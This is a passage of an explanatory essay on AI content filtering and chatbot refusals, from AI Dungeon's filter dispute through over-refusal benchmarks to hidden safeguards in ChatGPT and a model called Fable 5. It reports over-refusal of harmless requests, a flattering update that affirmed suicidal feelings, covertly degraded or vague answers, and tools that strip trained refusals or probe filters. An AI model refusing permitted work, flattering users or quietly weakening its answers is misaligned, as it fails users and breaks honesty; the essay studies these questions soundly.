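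These rates are invented, but the researcher's data show roughly how large the game was. The sample contained 3.9 million player inputs from stories created over four days. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter would have wrongly flagged about 39,000 of them, and the company had 20 employees. If the errors were independent, a player who wrote 100 harmless passages would have had a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag.

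False flags also make the loss of privacy worse. At the same rates, staff who checked every flag would read more than ten innocent passages for each guilty one. Mimi, a player who claimed to have written over a million words with the game, told Wired that players felt betrayed that their private fiction was being read. Mimi accepted that Latitude might want to police stories that other people could see. Another player, who had used the game to work through childhood sexual abuse, told Vice that it was like discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom". This complaint is about surveillance, and it would apply even to a filter that blocked nothing but reported what it found.

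Users also objected to Latitude's silence. According to *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023), the sudden change made an already opaque system harder to navigate and reduced users' trust. When the filter blocked something, it displayed a generic error message, "The AI doesn't know what to say." Finkelstein and Tien had argued twenty years earlier that blocking software should always announce that it has blocked something, and they had specifically ruled out generic error messages.

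Party politics played little part in press accounts of the quarrel, unlike those of the later one over Google's Gemini image generator and "woke AI". Latitude's reputation doesn't explain the anger well either, since players had been fond of the company until that week.

The rule against sexual content involving minors is still in force, but almost everything about its enforcement has changed. According to AI Dungeon's current guidebook, nobody reviews private single-player stories or penalizes players for what they write in them. The game also generates several possible continuations, so that it can offer another if one fails the filter. Latitude says that players now rarely have problems with filtering. If so, complaints faded once the company dealt with the errors and the snooping, which suggests that players mainly disliked these effects of the safeguard. But the players who minded most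 had probably left by then, which would also reduce complaints.

### Unfiltered rivals

Many players left, or at least looked for an alternative. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks. A reporter for Utah Business watched the Discord server of NovelAI, a new rival, grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before there was a product to try. NovelAI promised to avoid AI Dungeon's mistakes, and it used an open-source model that OpenAI did not control. The dispute's role in driving players away is well documented by the timing, NovelAI's promise and players who gave the dispute as their reason for leaving. But the dispute also included the privacy failures, so we can't attribute the departures to the censorship framing alone.

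Later links are harder to find, but one appears in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025), a study in which OpenAI's filters kept interrupting players' fight scenes. It cites AI Dungeon as a precedent and suggests running a private model without a restrictive filter. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found users of the chatbot service Character.AI complaining about its filter and recommending less restrictive rivals. These users could have objected to that filter without ever having heard of AI Dungeon.

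Early open image generators made filtering optional. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, included a filter for sexual images that people running it on their own computers could switch off. The simplest explanation is that anyone who has the code can remove a separate filter, even if the developer objects, though the developers may also have learned from AI Dungeon.

The supply of "uncensored" language models grew later still. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the number of new ones rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times. The report also describes Venice.ai, a company that commissioned an uncensored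 model and sells access to several.

Unlike AI Dungeon's rivals, the makers of these models remove refusals trained into the model rather than a separate filter. 10a Labs also points to practical reasons for the growth. Before late 2025, people published about 89 uncensored originals a month. Then a tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command, and the figure rose to about 338. The growth started two years after the AI Dungeon quarrel and accelerated when the work became easier, so it is weak evidence of the quarrel's influence. Sellers evidently find the word "uncensored" useful, but their customers could have picked it up from the web-filter debate, from AI Dungeon or from their own blocked requests.

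### More accurate filters

Researchers have since greatly reduced error rates. Anthropic has built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that one version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations with Claude by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 0.05% in a trial that flagged live traffic without acting on it.

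The newer system reads each answer together with the request, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous answer in a riddle or code. A check that needs little computing power looks at every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block. A false alarm from the first check uses some computing time but does not bother the user. In 1,700 hours of trying to defeat the system, no tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight of the forbidden test questions.

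At a rate of 0.05%, the new filter would block 50 of 100,000 passages, including those it was right to block, compared with 999 wrong flags in the earlier example. This difference shows that much of the old problem was technical, though it probably overstates the improvement, because text about weapons of mass destruction is easier to tell apart from everyday writing than text about sex or children.

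AI Dungeon may have influenced this progress, but any influence is undocumented. Cunningham and colleagues say that the earlier version's refusal rate and running costs had limited its use, and any company whose filter annoyed paying customers would have the same motive to improve it.

Making a filter more accurate also doesn't help people who disagree with its rule. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who had tried writing with language models said they needed to start with material that might be offensive and then tone it down themselves.

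### When the word is accurate

Some filtering of AI output is plainly censorship. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, collect examples from China, where AI companies must reportedly prepare a list of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models have to decline. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also watched a model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged it.

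Ball and Hackemann, of LMU Munich, argue that safety methods serve whoever sets the rules. The training that stops a model from giving instructions for a bomb can also stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. They write that removing a subject from the training data is very expensive but leaves the model without information about it. Training a model to refuse is cheaper, but other people can undo it. Filters and hidden instructions are the most superficial methods and the easiest to change, which makes them convenient for a government or company whose demands keep changing.

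Their argument complicates the progress described above, because a more accurate filter is also a better tool for censors. A government could block one political subject without affecting related ones, so fewer people would notice. The effects may also cross borders, because a company that finds it costly to adapt its model to each country might apply the strictest country's rules to everyone.

The paper won an award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), so researchers have considered the comparison with censorship. The evidence for it comes largely from Chinese regulation and Elon Musk's changes to his chatbot Grok, so resentment of an early filter contributed little to the comparison.

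Ball and Hackemann consider several replies to their argument. One is that governments that want to censor AI don't need safety methods, because they can ban foreign models outright, as China has done. Another is that courts and constitutions restrain democracies. They answer that these protections depend on a government's willingness to enforce them. They add that in the United States, the First Amendment may even protect a private company that manipulates its own model's answers.

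Filtering isn't always censorship just because censors can use it. Ball and Hackemann largely accept this. They don't want alignment research to stop, because unprotected models can help criminals and have already been implicated in suicides. They count filtering as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it. AI Dungeon's ban on sexual content involving minors doesn't meet that description, but the unexplained error messages and automatic bans come closer, because players at first couldn't tell what the rule was.

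The older test, from the essay *Moderation Is Different From Censorship*, is whether a third party is blocking an exchange that both sides want. It gives a more mixed result. Latitude agreed with OpenAI that sexual content involving minors should be blocked, so blocking it was moderation. But Latitude wanted to offer its adult players sex and fantasy violence, and OpenAI's filter blocked both. In that respect, the players who complained of censorship had a point until August 2021, when the fallback let them continue with a slower model.

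## Why are chatbot refusals called paternalistic, and what did the complaint change?

The filters in AI Dungeon were separate from the model that wrote the stories. When a chatbot itself declines a request, people often complain that it is treating them like children. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, as when a chatbot won't discuss safer ways to take a drug that an adult has already decided to take. Many refusals don't fit this definition. A chatbot that won't explain how to build a bomb is protecting other people, and one that won't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program has misunderstood the question. Users call all of these refusals paternalistic, along with the lectures that sometimes come with them. Better training can correct the misunderstandings, but it can't settle who should decide in cases like the drug request.

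### How a model learns to refuse

After the first stage of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions. An early version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions helpfully, so OpenAI trained later versions to refuse them (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, *XSTest*, 2023).

Developers usually start by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it produces similar refusals. The model then writes several answers to each request, and a second program, called a reward model, scores them based on what it has learned from people's ratings about which answers they consider better. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

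A model can score well in this training by reacting to words instead of meanings. Suppose 95% of the training requests containing the word "shoot" are harmful. A model that refuses every request with that word will be right 95% of the time in training. But among real users, perhaps 99% of such requests are about cameras or basketball, so the same rule will be wrong 99% of the time. Röttger and colleagues call this reliance on words lexical overfitting.

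The wording of the refusals may make the problem worse. *Refuse without Refusal* split the training answers into a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and the reason for refusing. Training on the apology encouraged the model to rely on superficial cues such as "shoot" or "blow up". Models trained on the reasons alone refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. This makes sense, because a reason has to address the particular request, while the same apology fits every harmful one.

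### The chatbots of 2023

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest in 2023 to measure the problem. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to make one's wife explode with laughter. Another 200 questions look similar but are unsafe, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Three of the researchers graded the answers by hand. The table shows how often each model refused the safe questions. A system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message.

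| Model | Refused outright | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, cautious system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Llama 2, which Meta had released that July, did worst. It refused outright 24 of 25 questions that were safe only because of their setting, such as a video game. Asked about killing someone in *Call of Duty*, it declined to advise on harming anyone "whether in a video game or in real life". Without the system prompt, it would help build a weapon in *Minecraft* but still called it unethical to discuss how to beat one's partner at checkers.

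Meta soon dropped the system prompt, which eliminated 60 of the 95 outright refusals. Röttger and colleagues say Meta did so in response to an early draft of their paper and other criticism. Although this is the critics' account rather than Meta's, the episode is the best-documented case of complaints about refusals changing a product.

Criticism also pushed one company toward more caution. Mistral's model answered almost every safe question, but it also complied with the most dangerous ones. After the researchers shared these answers with Mistral, the company added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and wrote the cautious system prompt as an alternative. With that prompt, the model refused 24 safe questions outright, up from 2.

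Even in 2023, GPT-4 did fairly well on both counts, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions and answering nearly all the safe ones, apart from those about privacy. But the two goals still tend to conflict. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, tested 32 models and found that the safer ones generally refused more harmless requests, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench*.

### Refusals in 2026

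False refusals on everyday sensitive subjects have become rare, at least in companies' own tests. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmless requests in 16 sensitive areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them without a system prompt, and 0.34% with the instructions it receives on the Claude website. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. Like Llama 2's system prompt, they made the model more cautious, but they added far fewer false refusals. The numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because Röttger and colleagues designed their questions to provoke false refusals.

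Anthropic also ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, which greatly affect refusals in some fields. By the same method, the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests without a system prompt. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

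Biologists therefore have much more to complain about than most users. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence gave 19 models 141 protein-design tasks. The tasks came in sets of three with the same wording but different targets. In one set, the model had to design a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, then one that binds to a protein from tuberculosis bacteria, and then one that binds to a toxin controlled by the US government. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, depending on the model.

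A model could refuse often without being good at recognising danger. One way to measure that skill is to subtract the share of harmless requests a model refuses from the share of risky requests it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky tasks, so it had presumably begun to refuse more of the harmless ones.

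The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for others, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 78. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same type of reason. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests that the refusals come from something in how users access the models, rather than from the models themselves. If so, a biologist who blames Claude's training for its refusals may have been blocked by a filter.

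Results can also depend on how the user accesses the model. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found systematic differences in moderation between chatbots' websites and their programming interfaces, which most benchmarks use. Some improvements also still involve trade-offs. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor in a set of programming tests, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

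### How users judge a refusal

The largest body of evidence on users' reactions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models the same question and choose the better answer. The site hides the models' names until the user has voted, so a company's reputation should have little effect on the result. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right 88% of the time. Pasch then used the classifier to sort the answers in 49,938 of these comparisons.

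Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests, and many of the rest ended in ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% overall and only 4% against ordinary answers. Technical refusals, in which a model says it lacks the information or ability to help, won 16% overall and 13% against ordinary answers. The gap between the two kinds of refusal remained after Pasch controlled for which models were competing and how long their answers were.

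Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal may seem paternalistic because it appears to judge the person asking. That is plausible, but the votes can't confirm it because they don't record reasons. Ethical refusals and refusals due to inability also follow different questions. If one model refuses because it can't look up today's gold price and the other makes up a figure, a sensible user might well prefer the refusal.

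About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that OpenAI's moderation software did not flag as harmful, many of which were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of contests when the prompt was flagged and 7% when it was not. Longer refusals also did better. But even when the software flagged a prompt as seeking help with something illegal, refusals won only 15% of the time, so refusing only harmful prompts would not be enough to make refusals popular.

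The wording of a refusal also affects how people react to it. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about technical limits and one about company policy. People found brief denials that gave no reason the most frustrating and the least useful. They generally liked denials that redirected them to something else.

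Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, varied both the style of a chatbot's answer and the user's motive. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight answers. Before each question, participants read a motive to adopt. For example, a request for classic jokes might come from someone compiling a light-hearted book or from someone who wanted to adapt the jokes to offend people. The chatbot then gave a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offered a related subject, or what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out anything a person could act on.

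Participants liked full answers best, whatever their motive. Of the alternatives, partial compliance hurt their opinions least, less than half as much as a flat refusal. Motive by itself explained almost none of the variation in ratings. However, the participants were only playing a part, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to it, so the result is little evidence about people who actually intend harm.

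Partial compliance has a drawback that these ratings may not capture. As Zheng and colleagues define it, the answer appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, without saying that the model is holding anything back. Participants rated each answer immediately, before they could have tried to use it. Someone who later learned that a chatbot had been vague on purpose might trust it less than one that had openly refused. Finkelstein and Tien's old demand that blocking software announce when it blocks something would rule out partial compliance.

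Developers' training methods also seem to discourage partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last. Several preferred a flat refusal when the user's motive was malicious. If developers train on such scores, their models will learn the style of refusal that people like least.

Refusals may also affect which companies' models people use. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same website (since renamed LMArena) to estimate how users would divide among models. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for users who made risky requests. They estimate that forcing every model to follow the same moderation policy could strengthen the proprietary companies.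 The study modeled users' choices and did not observe customers leaving, but its estimates fit the growth of unfiltered rivals after the AI Dungeon dispute.

None of the four studies tests whether a first encounter has lasting effects. Pasch looked only at single-question conversations, and the votes don't show how long each user had been using chatbots. Zheng and colleagues varied the order of the refusals so that it would not distort their results. Their data might still show whether people who saw a flat refusal first rated later answers lower, but only within a single sitting. A bad first encounter was easy to have in 2023. Someone who asked the original Llama 2 five random questions from XSTest's safe set had about a 91% chance of getting at least one outright refusal.

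### From complaint to written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced a major revision in February 2025, OpenAI promised "intellectual freedom" and declared that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model did no significant harm. Models would still refuse to give detailed instructions for a bomb. OpenAI also said that models should help users "make their own best decisions", which is close to what critics of paternalism had asked for, though the announcement did not mention paternalism.

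Politics explains the timing at least as well. OpenAI published the revision 23 days after Donald Trump returned to office, when complaints about politically biased chatbots were prominent on the American right. The announcement encourages models to answer politically sensitive questions without promoting an agenda, which responds more to complaints about bias than to those about excessive caution. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it wanted its models to be useful to customers. The company said it had used feedback on the first version, published in May 2024, but didn't say how much of that feedback concerned refusals.

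In August 2025 OpenAI also changed the training. Its older method taught a model to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. The new method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, evaluates the answer instead, penalizing breaches of the safety rules according to how serious they are and rewarding safe answers for being helpful. A question about igniting fireworks, for example, could come from a display technician or somebody making a bomb. The model can explain the general principle and refer the user to professional manuals without giving exact figures.

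OpenAI said it made this change because a request often doesn't reveal what the user intends. A model that guesses the intent will refuse some innocent people and help some dangerous ones. This technical argument would hold even if nobody had complained of paternalism. The result resembles the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred, except that the model can state openly what it is leaving out.

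Anthropic addressed the complaint more directly, in its written rules for Claude. These rules, called a constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, call paternalism and moralising disrespectful. They tell Claude not to refuse reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and not to condescend to people about their ability to handle information. The constitution also gives a commercial reason for being helpful, which is that Anthropic regards its commercial success as central to its mission.

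When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily. This supports a simple account, in which users complained about a fault and the company worked to correct it, more than the idea that early refusals left a lasting stigma on the technique. Companies still train their models to refuse, and they have mostly argued about when and how.

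### The case for caution

Users' ratings are a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred a full answer even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, and the ratings didn't include the views of possible victims. Protecting users from themselves is harder to justify than protecting others, but many critics of paternalism accept exceptions. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic argument against paternalism, didn't apply that argument to children. Others would also intervene when someone is in a crisis and can't make a free choice.

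In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its models' rules on self-harm in the year before his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT fairly restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems.

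In this case, pressure for caution led to a change that its author explained at the time. The lawsuit and the complaint about paternalism concerned the same product in the same year but called for opposite changes.

Recent tests show that borderline cases remain difficult. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reported very few false refusals, but also some worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with these through the website's system prompt. Of the five recent Claude models Anthropic compared, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of false refusals, but without a system prompt it also handled the smallest share of harmful requests safely. Much of the shortfall involved illegal drugs. In one test, the model refused to name a dose for an injection but then described how to make the injection safer. A drugs charity might call that harm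 reduction, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted such procedural detail as a failure, even in many answers that discouraged drug use.

But doing better on one measure doesn't always mean doing worse on the other. Mythos 5 refused only 0.03% of harmless requests and scored highest of the five on harmful ones, at 97.09%.

### Treating adults like adults

OpenAI responded to the conflict by setting different rules for adults and teenagers. Three weeks after the Raine lawsuit, Altman (2025) described in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* a principle that the company called "Treat our adult users like adults". Adults could ask for flirtatious conversation or for help with a short story that depicted a suicide, but teenagers could get neither. If a teenager seemed to be considering suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents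 and the danger was imminent.

Such a policy requires the company to know who is an adult. Altman said OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, treat users as under 18 when in doubt, and sometimes ask for identification. He conceded this was "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile.

OpenAI began using the system in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software estimates a user's age from how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use, and the age the user has given. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and depictions of self-harm. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

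Treating users of uncertain age as children protects more teenagers, but it also misclassifies more adults. If the system misjudged 1% of adults, a million out of every 100 million would have to either take a selfie to prove their age or use a chatbot meant for teenagers. Those who refused the selfie would get the treatment the policy was supposed to spare them. Even the adults it judges correctly have to let it analyse their habits.

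By June 2026, the checks themselves were drawing complaints. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), reported on a developer's screenshot of ChatGPT asking for an identity document and a live video selfie. Some commenters compared it to opening a bank account, and others proposed switching to models that run on their own computers. ifeng also wrongly claimed that OpenAI had introduced age prediction without an announcement; the company had published an explanation the same day. But a public announcement doesn't guarantee that an individual user knows about a restriction. OpenAI's explanation directed users to their account settings to check whether the safeguards applied to them.

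Here the answer to one complaint clearly provoked another. Some of the anger resembled the reaction to AI Dungeon's staff reading private stories, but the evidence is a handful of comments that a news site selected, so it doesn't show how many users objected or left.

Critics on the other side thought OpenAI had still done too little. In August 2026 the company introduced a stricter mode for teenagers and said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Less than two months later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the product, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the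 promised guardrails did not work as OpenAI had described.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT. The court had not ruled by early October, according to *Age Verification Florida* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software. If the court agrees, more adults may have to prove their age.

Adults are also still waiting for one of the freedoms that age checks were supposed to allow. In October 2025, Altman said that verified adults would be able to generate erotica starting that December. The Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that, after repeated delays, the feature still had no launch date by September 2026.

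## What happened when companies applied safeguards without telling users?

A refusal or an age check shows users that a rule exists. Other safeguards change which model answers a message, or how well it answers, and the reply looks like any other. OpenAI used one of these in ChatGPT in September 2025, and Anthropic used another in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both companies had published something about the safeguard before the protests began, but neither told users when it affected an answer.

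### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI's safety router was software that checked messages for sensitive or emotional topics and passed the ones it flagged to a stricter model. According to The Decoder, the problem began in spring 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it affirmed users' destructive feelings, including suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update. On 2 September, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, the company announced a routing system for moments of "acute distress".

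The router covered much more than that. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, lex-au dates the discovery to 27 September, when app data showed ChatGPT sending messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. Harmless personal messages often triggered the router, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. A second model apparently handled requests that might involve something illegal. These findings come from one user's tests and other users' confirmations, so they don't show how often the router misfired across all of ChatGPT.

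Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI had started testing the router, that it worked on one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". Being able to ask was little help to users who didn't already suspect a switch. Because the router could choose a different model for each message, users who asked afterwards might learn only which model was answering that question, not which had answered the earlier ones.

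Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that paying users were especially angry. They had chosen a model from a menu, which one of them called "basically UI theater", and they could not turn the router off. Others complained of paternalism, although BusinessGhana reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* that many experts and users welcomed the new protections.

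It is hard to say how much of this anger was about secrecy. A month earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between models for reasons unrelated to safety, and that router had already caused a backlash (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Many users had also demanded GPT-4o back because they found GPT-5 cold. Some of them would probably have resented being switched away from GPT-4o even if every message had carried a notice.

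OpenAI kept the router and gave itself 120 days to improve its new protections. It later introduced age prediction. Altman had announced that plan on 16 September, 11 days before the discovery, so the plan was not a response to adults who felt they were getting a child's version.

A better test of whether OpenAI had changed its practice came in February 2026, with its programming tool Codex. A customer writing in *Ask HN* (2026) noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different, turned on its logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering requests meant for the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was using classifiers to look for suspicious cybersecurity activity, and had warned in *Trusted access for cyber* that they might affect legitimate developers. A user in the company's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* passed on OpenAI's plan to add notices wherever Codex runs. By the end of April,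 Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) described a notice in the product as well as the model's name in the logs.

Less than five months after the ChatGPT complaints, OpenAI again switched models without telling users. It added notices to Codex only after a second group of customers had complained. The September protest is therefore unlikely to have caused the change, except perhaps as one complaint among several.

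### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, but adds extra safeguards. Classifiers screened for requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic said more than 95% of sessions had no requests rerouted this way.

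Fable 5 was to handle requests about building frontier language models differently: it would still answer them itself, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. Anthropic has since replaced the passage describing this in its system card, the long safety document that accompanies a new model, but Willison (2026) preserves the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the prompt; using steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes; or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small number of the model's weights or adds a few new ones.

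Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still have been heavily affected. If all the affected requests came from them and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they each sent ten times the average, it would have weakened at least 3%.

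Anthropic's stated reason, in its *System Card* (2026), was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. The company admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore that rule.

Early prototypes that weakened Mythos 5 from the inside also made it fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show what Anthropic called apparent distress. The company reported that the version it launched did not increase these signs.

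### "Secret sabotage"

Critics found the passage, on page 13 of a 319-page document, within hours. They were reacting to the announced policy, because weakened answers were designed to be hard to identify. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Ball thought it would strengthen the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Yitz had predicted in 2022 that this kind of spillover could occur from one safeguard to the whole field, but Ball was predicting other people's opinions and had not measured them.

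The critics included at least one former Anthropic employee and safety experts who usually side with the company. This suggests the criticism didn't just come from an existing dislike of Anthropic, though the company had faced complaints earlier in the year about unannounced changes to its programming tool.

Anthropic gave way late on 10 June, the day after the release. It said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Users would now see when a request about frontier AI development fell back to Opus 4.8, as with requests about biology. Programmers who connect to Claude directly would get a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have Opus answer instead. The company published a revised system card on 11 June.

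Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, had been one of the harshest critics. His essay, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, offers an unusually good comparison because it judges hidden and visible safeguards from the same company, in the same model, on the same day. Lambert found the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He called a model that became less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". The comparison is imperfect because the hidden safeguard also targeted Lambert's own field. But when Anthropic made that safeguard visible and kept the same target, he praised the change, which suggests that secrecy was a large part of his objection. He added that the change did "not fully address the trust that has been broken".

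It is difficult to measure how long that distrust lasted. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models for an unrelated reason, and Anthropic suspended the models until 1 July. It would be hard to distinguish any customers who left over the hidden safeguard from those who left because the model was unavailable.

### The trade-off between hidden and visible safeguards

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic told developers why it had originally chosen a hidden safeguard. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, so the company could release it quickly "with very few false positives".

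Hidden safeguards are indeed harder to probe. Someone trying to get past a visible filter can send a request, see whether the notice appears, reword the request and try again. A hidden safeguard returns only a somewhat worse answer, which might be the model's own mistake. If Fable 5 solved 80% of a set of engineering tasks at full strength and 60% when weakened, a tester would need to try about 80 tasks with each of two wordings to find out whether one escapes the safeguard and the other does not (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). With a notice, one request with each wording would often be enough.

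Honest users face the same difficulty. In this example, tasks fail 40% of the time when the safeguard intervenes and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so a single failure doubles the odds that it has intervened. For a typical user, that raises the probability from about 0.03% to 0.06%, so they would reasonably blame the model or their own instructions. A researcher who sees a mistaken flag can switch to another model, but without seeing it they might spend days looking for a fault in their own code, or publish a wrong result.

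The claim about false positives is also plausible, but there is less evidence for it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around the company's visible cybersecurity filter. The filter blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a person who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. If attackers can't see where the boundary is, the margin can presumably be smaller. When Anthropic made the AI-development safeguard visible, it warned that users might get more false positives, but its statements included no error rate for either version.

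The trade-off also involved speed, since Anthropic could have delayed the release until it had a visible filter that was accurate enough. Lambert argued that a company for which safety was truly non-negotiable would have waited, and asked why there was a classifier for biology but not for AI research. Anthropic announced one for AI research within two days, so a visible version was evidently feasible, with some loss of accuracy.

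The trade-off also leaves out how secrecy affects honesty. Critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them that it wouldn't. The hidden safeguard resembled the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues' participants had preferred to a flat refusal. Unlike those participants, Fable 5's users knew that the model might be holding back on purpose, and many reacted much worse. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as the Opus models, and mkotlikov described the result in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* as "Premium rates for degraded output".

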